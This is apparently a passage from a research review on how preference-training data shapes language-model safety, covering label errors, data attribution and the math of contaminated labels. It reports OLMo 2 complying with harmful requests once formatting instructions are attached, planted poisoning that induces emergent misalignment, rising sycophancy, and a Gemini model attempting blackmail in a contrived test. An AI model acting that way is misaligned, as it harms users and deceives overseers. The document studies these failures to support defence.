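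These estimates also depend heavily on the arbitrator. In the test data, the method flagged 450 of 8,552 pairs, and Gemini confirmed 191 errors. Song and colleagues then gave the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. All three models reached the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs. At least two of them confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed 38. The models differed mainly in how much evidence they required to call a label wrong, much like the human annotators who disagreed about thresholds.

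Some evidence supports Gemini's verdicts. Three other language models disagreed with about 37% of all the test labels, but with 73–83% of those that Gemini had called wrong. Song and colleagues acknowledge that these models may share Gemini's biases. The verdicts also matched the results of a training run. After 1,200 steps of DPO on the full training data, the model favoured the chosen response in 71% of clean pairs but in only 41% of the pairs with confirmed errors, because it had learned the opposite of those labels from the rest of the data.

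That result shows that the flagged labels conflict with the majority, but they could still be correct. If a few careful annotators had followed the developer's policy while everyone else ignored it, the careful labels would stand out and the model would fail to learn them. A consistent bias would also go unnoticed. If crowdworkers always preferred compliance for a certain kind of dangerous request, every pair of that kind would have neighbours that supported its label.

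Removing contradictions also made only a modest difference. When Song and colleagues flipped or deleted the confirmed errors and retrained from scratch, accuracy on the corrected test labels rose from 69.2% to 69.8%. DPO had apparently already been overriding many of the bad labels.

### Features that predict the label

To detect a bias that most of the labels share, a developer has to find out what the labels reward. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) does this in two steps. It first identifies how the two responses in a pair tend to differ, since a dataset in which both responses always refuse can't teach a model anything about refusal. It then tests which of these differences predict the label.

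Their method converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses such lists in terms of a few active features, reduces the difference to 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what they have in common. Another model then applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the description matches its activity. Finally, they fit a regression for each feature:

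P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β · z + γ · ℓ).

Here z is how much more strongly the first response shows the feature than the second, and ℓ is the difference in length. A positive β means annotators tend to choose responses with the feature even when length is equal.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, including votes from LMArena, a website where users compare responses from two chatbots. The strongest effect in the LMArena data was that refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest signal, they found refusals of toxic requests, often next to an unsafe answer that the user had preferred. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who pools the two datasets therefore trains on contradictory preferences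 about safety.

The LMArena votes are sound evidence of what users like, but a developer who wants to teach safety with them needs to change some of the labels, and the refusal feature shows which ones. Movva and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the votes and tested it on the safety portion of RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. After they flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal signal, the score rose to 46.2%, with no clear change in the other portions of the benchmark. This small set of labels accounted for much of the problem, although the corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

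Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) reduced refusal rates on three sets of harmful requests. The average drop was 9.1 percentage points for one version of the model and 6.8 for another that differed in the final part of pretraining. Both versions were trained on the same votes, so measuring the data alone could not have predicted the difference.

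Across the datasets, feature decomposition captured about 67% of the predictive signal available to a full reward model. The embeddings also leave out the prompt, so the method can show that annotators dislike refusals, but finding out whether the refusals were justified requires reading the pairs. A feature can also predict labels without being the reason for them. In one dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, even though most annotators were politically left or centre. The examples suggested that annotators objected to sustainability advice because it was irrelevant to the question, but a model could still learn to avoid the subject altogether.

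### Separate ratings of safety

The regression is more informative when annotators also rate safety separately. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons that more than 700 clinicians made between medical answers. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. Using the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, the paper tested how well different groups of features predicted the clinicians' preferences. It measured fit by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that explains nothing and 1 for perfect prediction.

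| Features used to predict the preference | Pseudo-R² | Reported share |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 | 48.3% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 51.6% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 0.1% |
| All features together | 0.731 | – |

The shares don't cleanly separate safety from surface features, because each is a pseudo-R² divided by the sum of the three, and the groups overlap a great deal. By these shares, safety explains slightly less than half of what clinicians prefer and surface features slightly more. But adding the surface features to the safety ratings raises the fit by 0.180, from 0.551 to 0.731, and adding the safety ratings to the surface features raises it by 0.143. More than half of what the full model explains could therefore be credited to either group. Completeness is also hard to call superficial in medicine, because leaving out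 a warning sign can hurt the patient.

Comparing the ratings directly gives a better idea of ε. In 4.0% of the pairs, clinicians preferred the answer they had rated less harmless. In 46.0%, including these, they rated the preferred answer no higher on harmlessness than the other. Most of these are ties, where something other than harmlessness must have decided the preference. With harmlessness as the target, ε would be 4% if only contradictions count and 46% if ties count too. Ties matter less when the target also includes accuracy, and only 19.8% of the preferred answers had no advantage on any safety-related rating.

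Contradictions and ties may also affect the model differently, because a contradiction pushes it away from the target, while a tie teaches it whatever else the annotator liked, which may be harmless. Developers can distinguish the two by collecting separate ratings, but this takes a lot of work because annotators have to assess every response on every criterion that matters to the developer.

### Predictions from the model's own activations

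The methods so far describe the data, but a developer also wants to know what a particular model will learn from it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire try to predict this from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They mainly studied Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train the OLMo 3 models.

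They trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been through SFT. They then ran the chosen and rejected responses through the model and grouped the features that tended to be active together. One version of the method sorts pairs by the topics of their responses, ignoring which response won. Within each topic, it measures how much more often a group of features appears in chosen responses than in rejected ones, and subtracts the same figure for the rest of the dataset. The subtraction matters because chosen responses are often longer and so activate more features of every kind.

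The other version sorts pairs by prompt. This can separate data that rewards refusing dangerous requests from data that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice. An overall count of refusals would combine the two.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model with DPO and compared its responses before and after. The topic-based predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the features changed (R² = 0.9), and the prompt-based predictions for 58%. They attributed the lower figure to the fact that many groups of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. These strong results show that the model moves towards what distinguishes chosen responses on familiar prompts. However, the test used prompts from Dolci and measured the changes with the same kind of features that had produced the predictions, and it is harder to predict how the model will behave in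 unfamiliar situations.

One of the predictions concerned safety. Dolci contains pairs in which the chosen response complies with a dangerous request and the rejected response refuses. Many of the requests are disguised as fiction, such as one that casts the model as a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. After DPO, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters refused fewer harmful requests. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the 70-billion-parameter model was trained on a different dataset, Tulu 3, and showed the same combination of better general performance and weaker safeguards. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, so some of the drop in refusals was an improvement.

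The method can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, gives the example of a group of prompts asking for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a request that a standard safety evaluation is unlikely to include. The preference pairs favoured responses containing these stories, and the trained model became more willing to write them.

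Bhalla and colleagues also planted a known defect. They rewrote the SFT responses for 5% of prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the DPO prompts, they used a chosen response that mentioned goblins and a neutral rejected response. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated questions. A small share of consistently off-target data can therefore have a large effect, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the preference pairs and how much from SFT. Goodfire reports that the method both identified the goblins and removed their effect. The published experiment is better evidence for removal than for identification, because the researchers knew which trait they had planted and built a detector for it from separate examples.

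Finding an unwanted behaviour did not always make it possible to fix. The prompt-based version identified four: flattering users who posed speculative physics questions, writing dubious fan fiction, recognising benchmark questions, and inventing links on sensitive topics. All four increased after DPO. The best intervention reduced each on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable. The model still wrote some dubious fan fiction after Bhalla and colleagues filtered out the matching preference pairs. They found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data, which an audit of the preference pairs alone would miss.

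### When a shift in values is mostly a shift in refusals

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels try to predict changes in broader values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. They measured the values of OLMo 3 7B at successive stages of training. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO, in line with what Bhalla and colleagues found for refusals.

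Sun and colleagues predicted the changes using only the data and the model before DPO. For each pair, they took the difference between the model's activations on the chosen and rejected responses. They also derived a direction in the model's activations for each value and calculated how closely the differences aligned with it. The predicted ranking of changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the actual ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match.

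According to the researchers' summary for MATS, the research programme that supported the work, most of the change came from the model refusing less often, and their method had probably picked up on that alone. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method can forecast values that have little to do with refusal. The method is still useful for safety training, because a developer would want to know about a decline in refusals in advance.

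A longer account of the project, *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, describes a failure that matters more for safety data. Training OLMo on the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF made it less safe, even though the chosen responses in that data are safer than the rejected ones. The chosen responses were still much less safe than those the model would have written on its own. Any method that only compares the chosen and rejected responses will miss this problem, even if every label is correct. A developer can check for it by having the model answer the same prompts before training and comparing its answers with the chosen responses.

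### Effects that the content does not reveal

A preference dataset may also change behaviour that its pairs do not address. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled during the DPO stage. In 125,000 of the pairs from that stage, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the rejected one. Training on these pairs alone led to more sycophancy than training on another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged. In the Qwen pairs, the label depended only on which model wrote the response, as it did in the worst-performing sets that Wang and colleagues built.

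Bhalla and colleagues found no comparable rise when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci. General sycophancy was already high after SFT and changed little, and they found few clearly sycophantic pairs outside the physics questions. The two studies used different models and tests, so both results may be right. But if sycophancy can spread through neutral pairs, then finding no sycophantic content in a dataset is not good evidence that training on it won't increase sycophancy.

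Training on preference pairs that clearly express the intended value can still affect other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained separate models on each of 49 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, using both DPO and SFT, and measured the effects on 66 values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the model's activations when it applied the values was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45, though the highest possible for this type of prediction was about 0.89. Developers could use such predictions to decide which side effects to test for first, but the predictions are not yet accurate enough to replace testing the trained model.

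## Can a harmful behaviour be traced to the pairs that taught it?

Developers often discover a harmful behaviour only after training and must then trace it back to the data. Data attribution methods estimate which training examples caused a given behaviour. To test an estimate, researchers edit the suspected examples, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour weakens more than after a random edit of the same size. In these tests, researchers have traced lost refusals to particular preference pairs but have mostly failed to do the same for broader habits of style and opinion.

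Nobody knows in advance which examples in a real dataset cause a harmful behaviour, so most studies plant problematic ones. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), for example, scores each method by how highly it ranks the planted examples. A method that finds these may still miss a natural defect, so an accidental defect in Ai2's OLMo 2 models is an especially useful test.

### A safeguard lost during DPO

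Ai2 published versions of OLMo 2 from before and after DPO, so outsiders can see what that stage changed. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found that DPO had weakened the model's refusals. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests whether or not the user added an instruction about length, tone or format. After DPO, it still refused the plain requests but often complied when such an instruction was attached. For one request, the share of harmful responses went from 0% to 95%. The effect was stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version.

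Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They took 120 prompts of this type from it, generated 100 responses to each and had GPT-5-mini judge which were harmful. A safety test of plain harmful requests could easily have missed the problem.

### From the behaviour back to the pairs

To isolate the behaviour, they had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and attached between one and three formatting instructions to each. They kept only the 150 requests for which the SFT model was harmless with and without the instructions, and the DPO model was harmless without them but not with them. The method then works as follows:

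1. For each of the 150 prompts, run both models' responses through the SFT model and average its activations over each response. Subtract the average for the SFT model's response from the average for the DPO model's response. The mean of the 150 differences is the behaviour vector, b.
2. For each preference pair in the training data, run the chosen and rejected responses through the same SFT model and subtract in the same way, chosen minus rejected. This gives the pair's vector, d.
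3. Rank all the pairs by cosine similarity, (b · d) / (|b| |d|), which runs from −1 to 1.
4. Remove or relabel the highest-ranked pairs and repeat DPO from the SFT model.

A pair ranks highly if the difference between its chosen and rejected responses matches the change DPO made to the model. To check that b captured the right behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the SFT model's activations as it wrote. The model began to comply with harmful requests that carried a formatting instruction, but its responses to plain harmful requests hardly changed.

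In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude, explicit or demeaning request and the rejected response refused. Highly ranked prompts often contained detailed instructions on tone and format, much like the prompts that triggered the behaviour. OLMo 3's preference data contained similar pairs, and Goodfire found that DPO on a repaired version of the data produced similar performance gains without weakening refusals.

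The OLMo 2 data also contained pairs that taught the opposite. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen response refused and the rejected one complied. When Xiao and Aranguri grouped a random sample of pairs by similarity, they again found one cluster that rewarded compliance with harmful requests and another that rewarded refusal. Some of the rewarded refusals were doubtful, such as one that declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's programme. A developer who read a few dozen pairs could have concluded either that the data taught compliance or that it taught refusal.

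How Ai2 built the pairs helps explain the contradiction. For each prompt, several models from a pool of 20 wrote responses, and GPT-4o graded them against a rubric. The highest-graded response became the chosen one, and one of the others, picked at random, became the rejected one. Whether a refusal became the chosen one therefore depended on which models happened to respond and how GPT-4o graded the refusal relative to the other responses.

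### Editing the data and retraining

The full dataset has 378,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri tried three kinds of edit and compared each retrained model with one trained on the unedited data.

| Edit | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels of the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% |

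The first result is the strongest evidence that the ranking identified real causes. Removing 8% of the data eliminated nearly two thirds of the behaviour, far more than removing 30,000 pairs at random did.

Xiao and Aranguri take the success of swapping as a sign that many of the pairs were mislabelled. The pairs themselves are better evidence for this than the retraining result, because a swapped pair trains the model to refuse whether or not its original label was wrong. Swapping also slightly lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They report in the main text that removal did no harm on XSTest, the over-refusal benchmark, but according to the appendix, removal and swapping both slightly increased over-refusal.

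The 84% is hard to compare with the other two results. If the 20 models had contributed equally, dropping every pair that involved any of four models would remove about 37% of the dataset. Xiao and Aranguri also used four ranking methods to choose the four models, and each method gave a different set. The most effective set came from a variant that compares each pair with the 150 individual differences instead of their average. Filtering by model is still attractive in practice because it doesn't require judging individual pairs, and it did not significantly change the GSM8K score.

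They compared their activation ranking with two others. One ranked pairs by how much more toxic GPT-5-mini rated the chosen response than the rejected one. The other used gradients to rank pairs by how similar their effect on the model's parameters would be to that of 150 pairs that rewarded the harmful behaviour. Both did better than the activation ranking when the edit was smallest, at 3,000 pairs, but worse at 30,000.

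The activation ranking was also cheaper, at about $30 in computing time to score the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5-mini. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts, which the activation ranking and the gradient method both used but the toxicity ratings did not need. The search used two versions of each of 8,000 requests and generated 100 responses to each version from each of two models, so GPT-5-mini had to score about 3.2 million responses.

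### What the cheap ranking assumes

The classical tool for attribution is the influence function. It estimates how the trained parameters would move if one training example counted slightly more, and how that movement would affect the behaviour:

influence(z) = −∇φ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on example z, and φ is a number that measures the behaviour. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves as the parameters change. Researchers usually compute φ from the model's loss on a sample response. The method then tends to select training examples that share words with the sample, even if they have little to do with the behaviour.

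In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the sample with a concept, represented by a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as malice. They set φ = v · a, where a is the model's activation on a test prompt. In one test, they looked for the training data behind a violent response about revenge. The ordinary influence function pointed to text about legal terms and tax relief, because the response had mentioned regulations, while their version pointed to text about criminality and conspiracy theories.

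Both versions are slow, so Kowal and colleagues derive a shortcut. They leave out H and assume that whatever an example does to the model's activations on its own text, it also does to the activations on the test prompt. What remains is approximately

score(z) = v · [a(training response) − a(model's own response)].

Xiao and Aranguri's ranking has nearly the same form, but it uses the rejected response in place of the model's own. It therefore depends on the same assumption, which is most plausible when the training prompts resemble the prompts that trigger the behaviour, as they did in OLMo 2.

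Kowal and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. They fine-tuned models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, each half harmful and half benign, then removed the highest-ranked examples and trained again. Their full method did best on all four. The shortcut did well when the harmful half consisted of bad medical advice or objectionable opinions, which are close to the questions used to test for malice, but became unreliable when it consisted of faulty mathematics. A simpler version, which ignores the model's own response, sometimes failed to find the harmful mathematics examples at all. But the full method was much slower. It took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the work of estimating H, while the shortcut took 142 seconds and the simplest version 57.

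The simplest version worked best on a real dataset. Kowal and colleagues used it to rank OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic. SFT on all of the English data raised a model's malice score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the safest 5% gave the same instruction-following score and a malice score of 0.8. This is encouraging for data selection, but the malice scores were low throughout, and heavy filtering is practical when 5% of the data is enough.

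### Habits that survive filtering

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) tried to trace ordinary habits that OLMo 3 7B picks up in SFT. To make retraining practical, they shortened SFT to about 25,000 examples, 1% of the full set. They studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples with influence functions, a classifier trained on activations, a method modelled on Xiao and Aranguri's, and a language model judge. They then removed the top-ranked 10% or 25% and retrained.

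For most behaviours, none of the methods beat removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the 10% of examples ranked most responsible for the phrase did not change how often the model used it. The exception was refusal, where the classifier and the judge worked best.

The methods did work on a planted defect. Training a model on risky financial advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of such advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove.

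| Method of choosing | Bad-advice examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

Activation differences found fewer of the planted examples than influence functions did, but removing the ones they found halved the remaining misalignment. Scoring attribution methods only by how many planted examples they recover can therefore rank the methods in the wrong order.

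Rosser and Lee also removed every bold marker from the training data, and the model went on using bold just as often. One reader of the study tried a quick replication with help from Claude and found that removing bold from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of it. The reader also measured bold text in 69% of the starting model's responses, compared with 29% in the original study, and warned that the replication might differ in subtle ways. The result for bold text is therefore less certain than the others.

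### Why refusals are easier to trace

The training stage may explain the difference. Subtracting one response in a preference pair from the other cancels much of what they share and leaves what the label rewards. An SFT example has no second response to subtract, so its topic, tone and format all affect the score. Subtraction probably helps with DPO data, but the training stage can't be the main reason for the difference, because Rosser and Lee reduced refusals by filtering SFT data, and Kowal and colleagues' successes also came from SFT.

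The share of data removed is an even weaker explanation. Xiao and Aranguri removed 8%, while Rosser and Lee removed up to 25% and still saw little change. The scale of the experiments may matter more. After Rosser and Lee's shortened SFT, only 49% of the model's responses gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant, compared with 98% for the published model. They also tested each behaviour with only 100 questions, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

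The best-supported explanation is that some behaviours depend on a small, specific part of the data, while others can come from almost any of it. When Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone, or on reasoning problems alone, most of the habits still appeared, even though the coding problems contain no examples of habits such as telling users that their feelings are valid. The increase in refusals disappeared, but it returned when the researchers added the examples that the classifier and the judge had ranked highest for refusal.

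Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits before SFT, as part of a general assistant character, and that any assistant-like data brings out the whole character. The model's earlier training had included a good deal of such data. When they started from a version that hadn't seen it, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. Another reader proposed that cues for this character are spread through the text and no filter recognises them, which one of the researchers considered reasonable. However, SFT did seem to have taught the model to validate feelings, and filtering still failed to remove that habit from the main model.

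A June 2026 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team supports the same explanation and shows why the type of edit matters. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. When the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the trained model tended to doubt that the year was 2026 and to attempt blackmail in a contrived scenario. It did both less when trained on the original OLMo responses.

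The team then looked for the prompts responsible. The confusion about the year disappeared when they used the OLMo responses for just the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and the blackmail disappeared when they did the same for 540 role-play prompts. Dropping those prompts had almost no effect, because the remaining Gemini responses still led the model to the same behaviour. Attribution methods usually estimate the effect of removing a few examples, so they can correctly estimate almost no effect for examples that would still be worth rewriting.

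This may also be why swapping labels worked better than removal in OLMo 2. After a pair is removed, the model's behaviour on similar prompts still depends on the rest of the data, whereas a swapped pair trains the model to behave differently. The remaining data can come from other stages of training, as it did for the dubious fan fiction that Bhalla and colleagues could not fully remove.

Attribution is also less effective when most of the examples teach the same behaviour. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which 45% of its responses to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then edited the dataset and retrained the model, averaging the results for each edit over 12 runs. Removing a random 20% of the examples changed almost nothing. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate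 to about 40%, and removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. The ranking was informative, since training on only the most influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on only the least influential tenth gave a rate about 20 points lower. But a random 5% of the data was enough to produce the full effect, so a developer would have had to remove nearly all of it to prevent the misalignment.

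The most influential examples were not simply the most harmful ones. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% that WildGuard, a standard safety classifier, rated most harmful, the rate hardly changed. Influential examples tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but choosing data by these qualities worked less well than choosing it by influence score. The researchers found no convincing explanation for what made an example influential.

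The scores also depend on the model. Two training runs of the same model produced similar rankings, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Filtering OLMo's data with scores from Qwen or Llama models generally worked less well than using OLMo's own scores. A developer who switches to a new base model would therefore have to repeat the attribution instead of reusing an old list of suspect examples.

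## At what share does off-target data reverse the preference that is learned?

Gao, Alon and Metzler found that training still helped when 45% of the labels were noise. But Bhalla and colleagues got a model to mention goblins in half of its responses by adding them to 5% of the examples. A short calculation shows why the tolerable share can vary this much.

### One pair of responses

Suppose many annotators compare the same two responses to one prompt, and response a is the safer one. Under the target objective, its reward exceeds that of response b by t, so a fraction σ(t) of the on-target labels favour a. Another objective decides a share ε of the labels. Under that objective, a's reward exceeds b's by o, which is negative if the objective favours b. The share of all labels that favour a is then

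p = (1 − ε) · σ(t) + ε · σ(o).

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses a formula of this kind to examine what would happen if stressful work shifted annotators' preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives a version for any number of annotator types.

A reward model that fits this pair exactly learns a gap of log[p / (1 − p)], and DPO's β · g settles at the same value. The gap is positive as long as p is above one half. Setting p to one half and solving for ε gives the share at which the learned preference reverses:

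ε* = (σ(t) − ½) / (σ(t) − σ(o)).

If the off-target labels are coin tosses, o is zero and the formula gives 100%, so mixing them in shrinks the gap but never reverses the preference. With t = 2, the gap falls to 1.19 when 30% of the labels are coin tosses and to 0.15 when 90% are.

Opposed labels, which consistently favour the other response, do reverse the learned preference. With t = 2 and o = −2, the two objectives are equally strong, so the preference reverses at 50% off-target data. Random label flips have the same threshold, because flipping a label turns a gap of t into a gap of −t. A flipped label therefore lowers the average gap twice as much as a label chosen by coin toss, which is right half the time.

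With t = 0.5 and o = −3, the learned preference reverses when about 21% of the data is off-target. On-target labels favour the safer response only 62% of the time, while off-target labels favour the other response 95% of the time, so each off-target label offsets 3.7 on-target ones. The table gives ε* for other combinations of t and o.

| Target gap | o = −0.5 | o = −1 | o = −2 | o = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
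| t = 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 24% | 21% |
| t = 1 | 65% | 50% | 38% | 34% |
| t = 2 | 76% | 62% | 50% | 46% |

No single share of off-target data is tolerable in all cases, even for one pair. Safety training is often in the part of the table where a small share reverses the preference, because borderline requests have small target gaps and many people strongly dislike refusals. If the 31-point penalty for refusing that Movva and colleagues found in LMArena votes means a fall in win rate from 50% to 19%, o is about −1.45. Such votes would reverse a target gap of 0.5 once they made up 28% of the data, and a gap of 2 once they made up 55%.

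Here ε is the off-target share of labels for this pair and similar pairs, so the learned preference may reverse on borderline requests and nowhere else.

Contamination below the threshold still weakens the learned preference. Under the penalised objective, training multiplies the odds of a over b by exp(gap / β). With β at 0.5, a gap of 2 multiplies them by 55. If 30% of the labels come from an equally strong opposed objective, the gap falls to 0.63 and the factor to 3.5. Training can also amplify small biases in this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shift from 50% to 53% in the labels creates a gap of 0.12, which would more than triple the odds if β were 0.1. Their figures are illustrative, and they have no direct evidence that stress shifts preference labels.

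### Several responses

The calculation changes when a prompt has more than two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their mood, or the objective they were told to apply. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training over hidden contexts ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of winning against the other responses.

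This happens because one set of rewards usually can't reproduce a mixture of several. With two responses, some reward gap always fits the labels exactly, but with three or more the fit is usually a compromise. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, at the minimum of the loss, the average win rate the model predicts for each response equals its average win rate in the labels. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the responses in the same order as their Borda counts. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO ranks responses the same way.

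Take a risky request with three responses. A is a plain refusal, B is a friendly answer that gives away part of a dangerous method, and C is a terse answer that gives away all of it. Safety labels rank them A, B, C. Engagement labels, which reward whatever keeps the user interested, rank them B, C, A. Assume that every label follows its ranking exactly and that a share ε of the labels are engagement labels. Then:

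- A beats B and C in 1 − ε of the labels, so its Borda count is 1 − ε.
- B beats A in ε of the labels and always beats C, so its count is (1 + ε) / 2.
- C beats A in ε of the labels and never beats B, so its count is ε / 2.

B overtakes A when (1 + ε) / 2 is greater than 1 − ε, which happens once ε exceeds one third. When ε is between one third and one half, most labels still rank A above B, but the reward model scores B higher. The table shows the result at 40%.

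| Comparison | Labels that favour the first | Model's fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The model gives B a higher reward than A, even though A wins their direct comparison, because it has to fit all three comparisons together. B wins every comparison with C, while A wins only 60% of its comparisons with C. A still beats both B and C head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner in voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda counting can fail to select a Condorcet winner, as it does here with A.

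Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, proved a general bound on when the learned ranking fully matches one objective's ranking. In this example, that happens once the objective decides more than two thirds of the labels. The learned ranking therefore matches safety's until the share of engagement labels reaches one third, and matches engagement's above two thirds. In between, the learned order is B, A, C, which matches neither objective.

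More responses can lower the threshold further. Suppose both objectives rank several responses, including C, below B, and engagement ranks them all above A. With n responses in total, B overtakes A once ε exceeds 1/n, which is 25% for four responses and 10% for ten. This arrangement is unfavourable but plausible for refusals, since an annotator who cares only about engagement may well rank a refusal below every real answer.

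The result therefore depends on which responses the developers compared. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and adding more of them can change the learned ranking even when nobody's preferences change. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, raising the frequency of a third response from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated rewards for the answers to 1,519 opinion-survey questions and found that, for 20% of the questions, changing how often each answer was compared could change the Borda ranking.

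Other objectives do no harm where they agree with the target. In the example, B stays above C at every value of ε. Lin and Brown proved more generally that if every group of annotators dislikes unsafe behaviour strongly enough to outweigh its other preferences, the learned reward ranks safe behaviour above unsafe behaviour, whatever the mix of groups. They tested this in simulated movement tasks where one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model still scored safe movements higher than unsafe ones, but it overvalued the majority's preferred speed or direction.

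However, safety and helpfulness labels often disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful response above the safe one for 3.7% of the prompts. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained on about half of each. The same mixture thus reversed the preference on some prompts but not others. In this data, a prompt gave some indication of which objective its label followed, because harmlessness labels came mostly with provocative prompts. But jailbreaks are hard partly because they disguise which objective should apply.

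### Errors that follow a rule

So far, each prompt has had its own rewards. But a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a label on one prompt changes its predictions for others. This helps with random errors, because an error that favours a blunt refusal and one that favours a gentle refusal push the parameters in different directions and tend to cancel. Errors that follow a consistent pattern push the parameters in the same direction, and the model can learn the pattern as a rule.

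Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compare random label flips with flips that depend on the features, using a simple model in which the reward gap is a weighted sum of features. The direction of the weight vector determines which response the model prefers, and its length determines how strongly. If fewer than half of the labels are flipped at random and the features are spread evenly in all directions, DPO learns weights that are too small but point in the right direction given enough data. Flips that depend on the features can change that direction, even when they affect only a small minority of the labels.

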